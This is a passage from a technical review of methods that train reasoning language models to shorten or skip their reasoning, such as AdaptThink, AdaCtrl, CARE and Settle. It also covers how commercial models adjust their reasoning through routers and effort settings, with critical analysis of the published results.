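| MATH500 | 90.2%, 3,674 | 80.6%, 697 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 | 24.2%, 1,929 | 55.6%, 8,599 | 6.3% |

The share of no-think responses falls as the tests get harder, and within MATH500 it falls from level 1 to level 5. Accuracy was higher than in either original mode, so training also made the model better at solving problems. The researchers picked the model saved at step 150 of 314 because it balanced accuracy and length well. If they judged that balance on the test questions, the results slightly overstate the model's performance.

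The size of the bonus sets the trade-off between length and accuracy. With no bonus, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still skipped the reasoning trace on 70% of GSM8K and half of MATH500, because its short answers were often just as good. A bonus of 0.1 cut length by 64.5% on average and lowered accuracy by half a point compared with the original model.

AutoThink and Thinkless, also from 2025, train a model to make a similar choice. In Thinkless, by Fang, Ma and Wang, the choice is between short and long reasoning. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, Thinkless scored 81.9% and reasoned at length on 51.6% of the questions, while AdaptThink scored 82.0% and produced reasoning traces on only 23.2%. On AIME 2024, Thinkless reasoned at length on every problem.

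### Labelling the question first

AdaptThink's choice doesn't include a readable judgement of difficulty. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCtrl*, trained models to begin each response with the label "[Easy]" or "[Hard]" and then write a response that matches it. This training links the stated difficulty to the response, a link that seems to be missing when models make ordinary comments about difficulty.

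The researchers started from two conventional models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 14-billion-parameter version. For supervised fine-tuning they used DeepMath, which rates its problems from 1 to 9 for difficulty. They treated problems rated 5 or below as easy and had the conventional model write short solutions to them. For the harder problems, they used long traces from DeepSeek-R1. They kept only correct solutions, 4,000 short and 4,000 long, and put the matching label in front of each.

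Reinforcement learning then replaced the human ratings with the model's own results. The model answers each question 16 times, and the question counts as easy if more than 62.5% of the answers are right, which means at least 11. The total reward for a response is

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,r_{\text{label}}+0.5\,r_{\text{length}}.$$

The answer term is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The label term is 1 if the label matches the model's success rate, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if there is no label. The length term is 0 for responses labelled hard. For responses labelled easy, it is

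$$r_{\text{length}}=\frac{1+\cos(\pi L/L_{\text{longest}})}{2},$$

where $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the longest of the 16 responses. It falls smoothly from 1 for a very short response to 0 for the longest.

With these weights, a model has no incentive to label every question easy. On a hard question, the label "hard" scores 0.5. The label "easy" scores nothing for labelling accuracy and at most 0.5 for brevity, and a brief attempt at a hard question is also more likely to be wrong. However, the length term gives little incentive to shorten an "easy" response when another response is very long. If one of the 16 responses runs to 16,000 tokens, an "easy" response of 2,000 tokens still scores 0.96.

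The difficulty labels changed greatly during reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 7-billion-parameter model labelled most AIME problems easy, including about four-fifths of those on the 2024 test. By the end of reinforcement learning, it labelled more than 98% of AIME problems hard, and 99.9% of GSM8K problems and 76.2% of MATH500 problems easy. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against 16 fresh attempts per question and found that 93% to 97% were correct on AIME and GSM8K, and 87.8% on MATH500.

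The AIME and GSM8K figures are weak evidence, since a model that always wrote "hard" on AIME and "easy" on GSM8K would do about as well. MATH500 is a better test. If the model labels about the right number of questions there easy, always writing "easy" would be right about 76% of the time, so 87.8% is a moderate improvement.

Response length followed difficulty closely. From level 1 to level 5 of MATH500, the average rose from 363 tokens to 1,118, 1,838, 3,518 and 6,257. The researchers also forced each label in turn, which gives the following accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model:

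| Test | Conventional starting model | AdaCtrl, own label | AdaCtrl, forced "easy" | AdaCtrl, forced "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.6%, 273 | 91.0%, 349 | 90.8%, 314 | 92.6%, 2,058 |
| MATH500 | 73.0%, 629 | 74.0%, 3,196 | 70.8%, 653 | 71.2%, 5,960 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.3%, 1,806 | 21.3%, 16,890 | 14.6%, 1,652 | 21.7%, 17,563 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.1%, 1,174 | 19.2%, 15,749 | 10.0%, 896 | 22.1%, 16,115 |

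Forcing the label changes only the stated difficulty, as a causal test of difficulty comments would need to do. On the same GSM8K questions, the model wrote more than six times as much after "hard" as after "easy". When asked for $\log_2 64$, it used 252 tokens after "easy" and 1,144 after "hard", where it remarked that logarithms "can sometimes be tricky" and checked the result in several ways. A written judgement of difficulty can therefore control length once training has linked the two, but this result doesn't show that difficulty comments from ordinary reasoning models affect length.

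Extra reasoning did harm on some questions. When the researchers forced the label "hard" on MATH500 questions that the model had labelled easy, the model gained 27 correct answers and lost 47. In 32 of those 47 cases, it had reached the right answer and then changed it.

The claim that AdaCtrl shortens responses by up to 90% depends on which model it is compared with. On GSM8K, a model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces for every question averaged 3,897 tokens after reinforcement learning. AdaCtrl averaged 349, which is 91% fewer, but the conventional starting model averaged only 273 and was slightly more accurate. Most of the reduction also didn't depend on the difficulty rewards. A model trained on the same mixture of short and long examples, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, averaged 370 tokens. Short examples for easy questions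 were therefore almost enough to prevent overthinking on GSM8K, which supports the view that much of it comes from the examples a model copies.

### Deciding where length matters

Methods from 2026 mostly differ in how they decide which questions deserve longer reasoning. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, took difficulty from the length of another model's answers. DeepSeek-V3 answered 5,000 mathematics questions, and the researchers took the square root of each answer's length, standardised it, added 0.1 if the answer was wrong, and limited the result to between 0.2 and 1.8. If $D$ is this difficulty score, a response of $L$ tokens that contains a recognisable answer loses

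$$\lambda=\min\left(0.5,\frac{L}{9000}\right)(D+0.8)$$

from its reward, which starts at 1 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. A response from which the software can't extract an answer earns −1, whatever its length.

As printed, this formula does the opposite of what Wan and colleagues intend. A correct answer of 1,800 tokens earns 0.80 on the easiest questions and 0.48 on the hardest, so training favours short answers more strongly on hard questions, where they wanted to protect long reasoning. The score also barely distinguishes between easier questions, because standardised lengths average zero and every length up to slightly above the average becomes 0.2.

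After training, Qwen3-4B's responses were 67% shorter on GSM8K, 57% shorter on MATH500 and 20% shorter on AIME 2025, and accuracy held or rose. Wan and colleagues interpret the smaller reduction on AIME as adaptation to difficulty. A simpler explanation is their limit of about 8,000 tokens, since the original model already averaged 7,442 there and many of its responses must have been cut off. The researchers removed three parts of the method one at a time, but never the difficulty score. They also stopped training at step 60 based on results on MATH500, one of their test sets, and accuracy dropped sharply soon after that step. The gains may therefore come from an ordinary length penalty, with training stopped before accuracy dropped.

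*To Think or Not to Think* challenges the assumption that harder questions should always get more tokens. The study sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models and grouped the questions by how often the model succeeded. Response length hardly affected accuracy on questions that the model got right more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest for responses about as long as the average correct one, and fell for much shorter or longer responses.

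Part of this pattern follows from the method. Length can make little difference when success rates are near 0% or 100%. The researchers also measured length relative to the average length of correct responses, so correct responses cluster around that point by definition. Still, shortening a trace on an easy question seems mostly to save money, while on a partly solvable question it can change the answer.

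Their own method, CARE, sorts the 16 responses to each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

$$r=y+d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}},$$

where $d$ is −1 if the shorter half did better, +1 if the longer half did better, and 0 if they tied. This needs no difficulty score, but a single extra correct answer decides the sign. When the researchers recomputed $d$ from a random eight of the 16 responses, it matched the original nonzero sign only about three-quarters of the time.

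CARE also has no direct effect on the easiest questions, because if all 16 responses are right, the halves tie, every reward is 1, and the question doesn't affect training. Before any training, Qwen3-8B answered 87% of GSM8K questions correctly in all 64 attempts, so most questions like those in GSM8K would fall into this group.

CARE shortened Qwen3-4B's responses from an average of 11,078 tokens to 6,907 across four mathematics tests and raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 57.4%. But ordinary GRPO with the same length limit reached 7,767 tokens and 54.8%. About four-fifths of the reduction in length therefore did not require a length term, probably because responses that ran past the limit received no reward.

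SAGE-RL, from *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, keeps the reward the same but changes the responses that the model learns from. Of the eight responses to each question, two come from a search for efficient reasoning and six from ordinary sampling. Training favours the efficient responses when they are correct and others are wrong. Like CARE, it has no direct effect on questions that the model always gets right, so it can shorten responses to the easiest questions only if what the model learns from harder questions carries over.

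Kim and colleagues developed root-token policy optimisation, which they estimate needs about 2% of the computing AdaptThink uses for training. The model writes complete responses but is updated only on the first token, which determines whether a trace follows. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model both kinds of response. Reinforcement learning then samples eight responses with a trace and eight without for each question, and scores each group by its number of correct answers.

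They multiply the no-think scores by 1.0625 to favour saving tokens. The method as described then standardises the scores separately for each kind of response, which cancels the multiplication.

The results suggest that the model learned little about which questions need a trace. If it had chosen at random, with the same share of traces on each test, its expected accuracy would be the weighted average of the original model's accuracy with and without one. For Qwen3-8B, the comparison is:

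| Test | Share with a trace | Always a trace | Never a trace | Expected from random choice | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 25.0% | 96.6% | 84.1% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.4% | 74.4% | 25.4% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.1% | 64.8% | 20.8% | 44.2% | 42.5% |

The model reasoned more often on AIME than on MATH500, so it distinguished between the tests. Within AIME, its choices of when to reason were no better than chance, and it skipped the reasoning trace on nearly half of the problems even though almost all of them were worth reasoning about. The trained model could still solve more problems by reasoning, since its average accuracy over the three tests was 77.3% when Kim and colleagues forced a trace on every question and 62.0% when it chose whether to reason.

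They also report that when the model chose the wrong mode, it had mostly reasoned when it should have answered directly. In one example, a distilled DeepSeek model chose to reason about the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 and drifted into the formula for a sum of squares. At one setting on MATH500, they count 73 errors of this kind and 16 of the opposite kind. Those counts equal all the errors that the model made in each mode, which implies that it would have answered every one of those questions correctly in the other mode. This is not credible for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the split probably shows only which mode the errors occurred in.

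### Five trained methods on trivial questions

All of these methods learned from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested five of them on S1-Bench, whose simple questions mostly come from other subjects and are nearly half in Chinese. All the models started from DeepSeek's distilled models. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter versions, with the share of no-think responses in the last two columns:

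| Method | S1-Bench | MATH500 | No-think, S1-Bench | No-think, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2%, 454 | 92.0%, 3,593 | 0% | 0% |
| Arora and Zanette | 97.4%, 270 | 91.8%, 2,073 | 0% | 0% |
| Laser-D | 97.3%, 351 | 92.2%, 1,836 | 0% | 0% |
| ShorterBetter | 97.2%, 163 | 86.6%, 1,210 | 0% | 0% |
| AdaptThink | 97.0%, 317 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 26.1% | 76.6% |
| AutoThink | 91.8%, 66 | 91.2%, 2,146 | 93.3% | 12.0% |

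Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods either transfer poorly to simple questions or lose accuracy. Laser-D and AdaptThink saved about half of the tokens on MATH500 but only 23% and 30%, respectively, on the simple questions in S1-Bench. ShorterBetter lost accuracy on harder questions, and AutoThink lost it on S1-Bench, where the accuracy of its 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 81.5% to 60.1%.

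The conclusion understates the benefits of Arora and Zanette's length penalty. The penalty cut the 7-billion-parameter model's S1-Bench responses by 41%, almost the same proportion as on MATH500, and accuracy went up. It cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 62%, from 489 tokens to 185, and accuracy rose on S1-Bench, MATH500 and AIME 2024. Still, 185 tokens is more than four times what the small conventional models used.

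### Difficulty or familiar-looking questions

AdaptThink-7B skipped the reasoning trace on 99.6% of GSM8K and 76.6% of MATH500, but on only 26.1% of S1-Bench. S1-Bench questions are easier than nearly anything in MATH500, so a model that had learned to recognise easy questions in general should have skipped the trace on almost all of them. AdaptThink most likely learned to recognise easy mathematics problems and otherwise kept producing a trace, as it did before training. The Chinese questions in S1-Bench may also have contributed to the low rate.

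The model may also have been right to reason. AdaptThink's rule compares accuracy with and without a trace, and small distilled models may do worse without one even on questions that conventional models always get right. This happens on harder general-knowledge questions. On MMLU, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% with a trace and 51.2% without, a gap far above the 5-point allowance, so skipping only 16.4% of traces there was sensible. AutoThink's losses on S1-Bench are consistent with this explanation, though its training may have damaged its short answers in other ways.

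Having the AdaptThink model answer every S1-Bench question with and without a reasoning trace would settle this. If it did as well without a trace, its tendency to use one would come from the questions being unfamiliar. If it did worse, the trace would be worth the extra tokens.

AutoThink-7B has the opposite profile, answering without reasoning on 93.3% of S1-Bench, 12.0% of MATH500 and 3.0% of AIME 2024. This order is consistent with the model judging difficulty, but also with a much cruder rule, such as reasoning only about questions that look mathematical, or only about those longer than a sentence or two. S1-Bench can't distinguish these explanations because its questions are easy, short and mostly not mathematical. Short, hard questions from subjects other than mathematics would distinguish them.

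The later methods leave this gap open. Huang and colleagues tested AdaCtrl only on mathematics, and *To Think or Not to Think* tested CARE only on mathematics too. Kim and colleagues also tested their method on programming problems and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but both sets are hard. Their Qwen3-8B model reasoned on 67.2% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 25.0% of MATH500 questions, which at least shows that it didn't limit its reasoning to mathematics.

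Wan and colleagues come closest to testing simple questions outside mathematics, though many of the MMLU exam questions they used are demanding. On MMLU, their training cut Qwen3-4B's responses from 1,366 tokens to 534, and accuracy stayed at about 79%. Like Arora and Zanette's method, theirs penalizes length on every response, without asking the model to decide first whether a question is easy. The two results together suggest that training a model on mathematics to be brief in general carries over to other subjects better than training it to choose when to reason.

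## Training models to end their reasoning once the answer is settled

Length penalties and no-think choices train a model with one score for a whole response, and that score doesn't show where in a 5,000-token trace the model should have stopped. Settle (Brown et al., September 2026) trains the stopping decision directly. It marks points in the model's own traces where it should stop or continue, then adjusts the probability of the end-of-thinking token at those points.

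### Labels from finished traces

Brown and colleagues chose 50 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty and had Qwen3-4B answer each one 20 times, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In the 1,000 resulting traces, they treated paragraph breaks as natural stopping places, along with sentence endings followed by words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". If a trace had more than 40 stopping places, they kept 40 spread evenly through it.

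At each point they copied the text so far, added the end-of-thinking token and the start of a boxed answer, and let the model write up to 16 more tokens. This gives forced answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$, plus a last one, $a_T$, at the end of the trace. Point $j$ gets the label

$$y_j=\prod_{k=j}^{K}E(a_k,a_T),$$

where $E$ is 1 if two answers are mathematically equivalent and 0 otherwise. A label of 1 means "stop". A single later disagreement makes the product 0, which means "continue".

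In the pie-chart problem, the forced answer goes from the correct 107 degrees to 106 and back. The first 107 gets "continue" even though it is correct, and every point from the final return to 107 onwards gets "stop".

The rule comes from *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025). Applying it requires the rest of the trace, so it can supply training labels but can't be used to stop a model during generation. Rules that use only past answers do much worse. When Liu and Wang stopped a distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after ten identical answers in a row, its accuracy on MATH500 questions fell from 91% to 55%.

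Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, used two differently worded requests to force answers from the same unfinished reasoning traces. In the first tenth of a trace, the two answers differed 54% of the time, so an early forced answer is often a placeholder that the request produced. The model can repeat a placeholder many times before it works out the real answer.

### The two-part loss

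With $p(t_j)$ as the probability of the end-of-thinking token at point $j$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{j}\big[w\,y_j\log p(t_j)+(1-y_j)\log(1-p(t_j))\big]+\lambda\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

summed over all the traces. The first part raises $p$ at "stop" points and lowers it at "continue" points. The second part covers every other position in the response. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's next-token distribution $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the original model's, $\pi_0$, and is zero when the two are identical.

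The weight $w$ sets how sure the model should be before it stops. Suppose a share $s$ of the points that look alike to the model are settled. The first part is then smallest at

$$p=\frac{ws}{ws+1-s}.$$

With $w=0.10$, the setting Brown and colleagues mainly used, $p$ reaches one half only when about 91% of such points are settled. With $w=0.25$, the threshold is 80%.

Ordinary imitation gives the model only one example of stopping per trace, whereas 20,778 of Settle's 40,000 labels are for stopping. Training takes about an hour on one GPU. The trained model generates text as usual, without trial answers or an extra component.

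The KL term was essential. With $\lambda=0$, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 0.03%, and the grading software could find no final answer in 5,995 of 6,000 responses. The models repeated the end-of-thinking token or never wrote an answer. This probably happened because the first part of the loss concerns one token at a few positions, but the weights it changes affect every position, so without the KL term nothing stops the model from producing that token in the final answer too. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.40 prevented the collapse, with accuracy between 93.0% and 94.0%.

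### Savings on MATH500

With $w=0.10$ and a limit of 16,384 tokens, Settle cut Qwen3-4B's average response from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, or 39.9%. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%, a loss of 0.5 points that could be due to chance. These accuracy figures count a forced answer for any response that reaches the limit. Without forced answers, Settle's accuracy was slightly higher, at 94.4% against 93.9%, because more of its responses finished within the limit. Settle shortened Qwen3-8B's average response by 38.7% and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

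Brown and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the same traces, cut at their first settled answer. This model reached 87.5% accuracy with responses of 2,345 tokens, while Settle with $w=0.25$ reached 93.6% with 2,355 tokens. Adding a strong KL penalty to the imitation training raised accuracy to 93.0% but lengthened responses to 3,884 tokens.

A lower token limit did far worse than Settle. Limiting the original model to 4,096 tokens gave 87.7% accuracy at an average of 3,115 tokens. However, a token limit is a weak baseline. In another control, a model trained on shuffled labels still reached 86.8% with 1,296 tokens, while a limit of 2,048 gave 78.0% with 1,950. Much of Settle's advantage over a limit therefore comes from ending reasoning at natural breaks and then answering, which helps even when the labels are poor. Correct labels add the last several points of accuracy.

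In a separate sample of 500 traces, 87.8% reached the correct answer early and kept it at every later point. The median first such point came 21.1% of the way through the trace. In a sample with the higher limit, stopping each trace at that point would have cut the average length from 4,809 tokens to 2,065, though this requires the answer key. Settle achieved about 70% of that saving.

Stopping once the answer is settled was never likely to improve accuracy much. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 379 points in the reasoning of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model where it already had a correct answer. They let the model continue four times from each point. It kept the answer all four times at 348 of them, and continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In their tests on two distilled models, a perfect stopping rule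 would have raised accuracy by about two percentage points and saved 39% of the tokens.

### The rival methods

Liu and Wang leave the language model unchanged and train a separate controller on the same kind of labels. The controller is an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It takes the model's last-layer hidden state at each sentence and outputs a probability that the answer has settled. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it shortened QwQ-32B's responses by 48%, and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0%. On grade-school problems, it shortened responses by 44.5%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The GPQA results are hard to interpret because the models scored only 14% to 33% without the controller.

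Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) begin *The Halt Vector* with a steering experiment. They took correct traces from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and found the point where the model's probability for the first token of the right answer rose above 0.9 and stayed there. They then subtracted the average hidden state before that point from the average after it to get a direction $\hat{u}$. Adding more of $\hat{u}$ at layer 18 made responses steadily shorter, but adding, with the same strength, a direction linked to the model's confidence did not.

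They then trained the lower layers to produce the steered hidden state without outside help. The target at each token $t$ is

$$h^*(t)=h_{\text{base}}(t)+s(t)\,\frac{\alpha}{100}\,\lVert\bar h\rVert\,\hat u,$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$ is the original hidden state, $\lVert\bar h\rVert$ is its usual size, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $s(t)$ reaches its peak at the first correct forced answer and stays there. With only 24 training problems, this shortened reasoning by 20% to 24% on five test sets, with accuracy changes between −2.0 and +2.7 points.

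Training only the component along $\hat u$ failed much as Settle did without its KL term. At the strongest setting, responses grew 43% longer and accuracy fell from 81% to 57%. In both methods, training the model to stop worked only when the training also limited changes to the rest of the model's computation.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a method that looks for repetition in a model's reasoning. A small model converts each step into a list of numbers and compares it with the step before. When two steps are similar enough, PUMA asks the reasoning model for a trial answer. It stops the reasoning if two trial answers agree, the model is at least 98% confident in the first, and that confidence drops little afterwards. A fallback rule ends long traces that keep repeating. Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens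 on average without losing accuracy. The stopping points can also be used to train a model, and a version trained with reinforcement learning saved 34.9% of tokens on three tests.

Brown and colleagues ran all of these methods on Qwen3-4B and MATH500. The accuracies here are without forced answers, and the PUMA rows come from single runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 4,828 |
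| Settle, $w=0.10$ | 94.4% | 2,904 |
| Settle, $w=0.25$ | 93.6% | 2,355 |
| Liu and Wang's controller | 90.5% | 4,038 |
| Halt Vector | 93.8% | 4,165 |
| PUMA, applied from outside | 93.4% | 3,433 |
| PUMA, trained into the model | 93.1% | 2,803 |
| DEER, its most accurate setting | 94.8% | 3,153 |

Settle has the best combination of accuracy and length here, although DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, is slightly more accurate and uses 9% more tokens. The comparison is less favourable to Settle than it looks, because the trained version of PUMA had 293 examples, whereas Min and colleagues used 12,000 problems. Halt Vector also did much better on the distilled DeepSeek model it was designed for. It reached 92.3% accuracy there with 2,887 tokens, against Settle's 91.0% with 2,523, so neither method is clearly ahead on that model.

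### Other tests

Brown and colleagues kept $w$ at 0.10 and tested the same Qwen3-4B models on other benchmarks:

| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Settle | Tokens, original | Tokens, Settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 2,053 | 1,167 |
| AMC 2023 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 7,617 | 4,903 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 9,024 | 5,750 |
| Minerva (science and mathematics) | 48.2% | 44.5% | 6,536 | 3,327 |
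| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 55.9% | 8,565 | 7,433 |

The model uses fewer tokens on every test but doesn't stay as accurate on all of them, though most of the test sets are small enough for chance to shift accuracy by a few points. On 128 harder mathematics problems, $w=0.10$ lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 80.5%. A weight of 0.025 kept the accuracy loss within one point but saved only 10% of the tokens on MATH500.

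The saving is smallest on GPQA-Diamond, at 13%, although much more of the reasoning there could seemingly be cut. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* reports that, for a later version of Qwen3-4B, 71.6% of the trace on these questions comes after the best stopping point, though lucky guesses inflate this figure somewhat. Stopping behavior learned on mathematics seems to transfer only partly to multiple-choice science questions.

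On GSM8K, the easiest test, Settle still uses 1,167 tokens per grade-school problem, while a conventional model of similar size averaged 273 in Huang and colleagues' tests. Settle gets little training on the start of a trace, because the first labelled point comes at least 32 tokens in and none of the training problems were trivial.

Waiting times also don't fall in proportion to the number of tokens. When the model handled one request at a time, the median time fell from 13.3 to 7.7 seconds. In groups of 32 requests, total time fell only 7%, probably because each group takes as long as its longest response.

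### An easy question or a finished answer

A model could learn to stop early by recognising that a question is easy or that its answer is settled. Brown and colleagues' main evidence for the latter is that the trained model's end-of-thinking probability predicts whether its answer is correct at a given point and at every later one. Across 17,899 points in 498 traces, the trained model's probability had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for the original model's and 0.62 for a predictor that used only the number of tokens so far.

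When they then compared only points at exactly the same token count, the AUC was 0.81. Among answers that were already correct, it was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the original model.

These comparisons can't distinguish between the two explanations. Two points at the same token count come from different traces, and here each trace answers a different question. Suppose that at token 600 one trace has settled on the answer to a simple algebra problem, while another is still working through olympiad geometry. A model that had only recognized at the start that the algebra problem was easy would also give it the higher stopping probability. Lugoloobi and Russell's probes show that hidden states contain information about difficulty before the trace begins.

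Settle's training pushes the model towards more than a fixed judgement of the question, because such a judgement can't fit labels that change from "continue" to "stop" within a single trace. But a rule such as "stop after a few hundred tokens on easy questions and a few thousand on hard ones" could fit many of the labels without tracking the answer at all.

Another experiment suggests that requiring the answer to stay correct adds little. When Brown and colleagues labelled points only by whether the answer was correct at that moment, accuracy was 93.1%. Labels that also required it to stay correct gave 94.0%, with about 100 more tokens. At the lower token limit, the ranking of the two labelling methods varied.

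Halt Vector leaves the same question open. Jayabahu and Adeleke found a correlation of 0.70 between how much it shortened reasoning on a problem and how much of the original trace came after the first correct forced answer. Easy problems usually have the most text after that point, so the method could produce much of that correlation by responding to difficulty alone.

Comparing several traces for the same question would allow a direct test. At token 600, some will have settled on an answer and others won't, but the question's difficulty is the same for all of them. If the trained model's stopping probability is higher in the settled traces, that probability must depend on something about the progress of the reasoning.

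### When the settled answer is wrong

Settle's labels don't depend on correctness, so if every forced answer from some point on is the same wrong number, those points are still labeled "stop". Brown and colleagues argue that this is desirable because the rest of the recorded trace used tokens without fixing the mistake. These points made up 689 of the 40,000 training points, or about 3% of the "stop" labels. Using the answer key to remove them made little difference on MATH500.

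The argument is weaker for traces that the software cut off. Of the training traces, 45.9% reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, so their final answers were forced from unfinished reasoning. Some of the wrong answers might have changed with more reasoning. Mo and colleagues examined 134 cases, from traces with an even lower limit, in which forced answers agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had truly settled in only a quarter of these cases.

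The greater risk is with questions that look easy but aren't. If a model immediately decides on walking to the car wash and never reconsiders, Settle trains it to give that wrong answer sooner. If the model corrects itself later in the trace, the early points are labeled "continue", so the training preserves the correction. Brown and colleagues didn't test questions of this kind.

They also didn't test factual recall, programming, open-ended writing or trivial questions like those in S1-Bench. Liu and Wang's results on Natural Questions suggest that stopping at a settled answer can work for factual recall. Min and colleagues' PUMA saved 18% to 19% on programming problems while losing at most 1.5 points of accuracy, and saved 24% to 34% on questions with images.

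Requests with many right answers are likely to be harder for Settle, because it treats any change of answer as a sign that reasoning should continue. A model asked for a four-digit number may give a different forced answer at each point in its reasoning, all of them correct. Settle would label nearly all of those points "continue" and train the model to keep reasoning.

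## How commercial models adjust their reasoning

Researchers tested Settle and most of the other training methods on small open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also try to match the amount of reasoning to the request in their commercial models, but they publish much less about how they do it. Their products use up to three mechanisms. A router chooses which model handles a request. The chosen model then stops reasoning sooner on some requests than on others, which the companies call adaptive or dynamic thinking. An effort setting, which the user picks or leaves at a default, raises or lowers the amount of reasoning overall.

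### Routers

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI, the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router partly on records of users switching models by hand. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had removed automatic routing for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, who then got the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning one.

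A router can avoid a reasoning trace entirely on an easy question, but it can't shorten a trace that the reasoning model has already begun, which limits how many tokens it can save. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, even perfect routing saved far fewer tokens than perfect early exit.

Developers who send requests through an API, which lets other software use a model, choose the model themselves. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, and GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6 Luna for lower cost. Google has similar tiers, with Hydrogen below the Carbon and Argon models, which Google reserves for long and difficult reasoning (Rojas, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*).

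### Effort settings

OpenAI has described how effort settings work in its open-weight gpt-oss models. The setting is a line of text, such as "Reasoning: low", in the instructions before the user's question, and OpenAI trained the models to respond to it. If $e$ stands for that line, the stopping probability becomes

$$p(t)=\pi(\text{end-of-thinking}\mid e,\,x_{<t}).$$

If a low setting only raised this probability for all questions, it would shorten traces on easy and hard questions alike. Adaptive thinking is supposed to make the probability also depend on the question.

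The defaults differ between companies and between models from the same company. The table combines the levels that OpenAI lists for GPT-6.1 Sol, those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and those in Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its guide to reasoning:

| Model | Effort levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
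| Claude Fable 5.2 | five levels, up to max | high |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |

OpenAI's list of defaults leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. Google Cloud's table doesn't list Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* on 18 November. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a developer who switches from it to Fable 5.2 without choosing a level gets more reasoning and a larger bill.

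The same label can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. Hydrogen, the everyday model, has a higher default reasoning level than Carbon and Argon, which is hard to explain if "high" means the same amount of reasoning in all three. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* described that earlier generation's levels as relative allowances, with no guaranteed number of tokens.

Older models gave users more direct control. For Gemini 2.5, Google let developers set a soft limit on reasoning tokens, and a limit of zero turned reasoning off in two of the three models. Anthropic also used to accept a token budget, but Fable 5.2 rejects any request that contains one.

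The option to turn reasoning off is disappearing from the strongest models too. Claude Opus 5 users could turn it off at most effort levels, but Anthropic removed the option in Fable 5 and didn't restore it in Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't support the effort level "none", and the Gemini 4 models lack even the "minimal" level of some earlier Gemini models. If one of these models reasons too long about a simple question, the user can only choose a low setting or a different model.

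Prompting for less reasoning has also become less effective in at least one model. Fable 5.1 usually complied when told to answer without deliberating. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still reasoned at medium effort or above when given such an instruction, and the company advises developers to delete the instruction and lower the effort level instead. Lei and colleagues found that other models also kept reasoning when told not to, mainly on open-ended mathematics. Anthropic doesn't report how long Fable 5.2's reasoning is in these cases, so it may be only a sentence or two on an easy question.

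### Automatic adjustment

All three companies state that their models adjust their reasoning to the request without being told to. Anthropic describes a model that judges each request and decides whether to reason and how much, and recommends this for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests. OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. Google makes a similar claim in *Gemini thinking*, and warns developers in Google Cloud's *Thinking* that a model may answer some requests with no reasoning.

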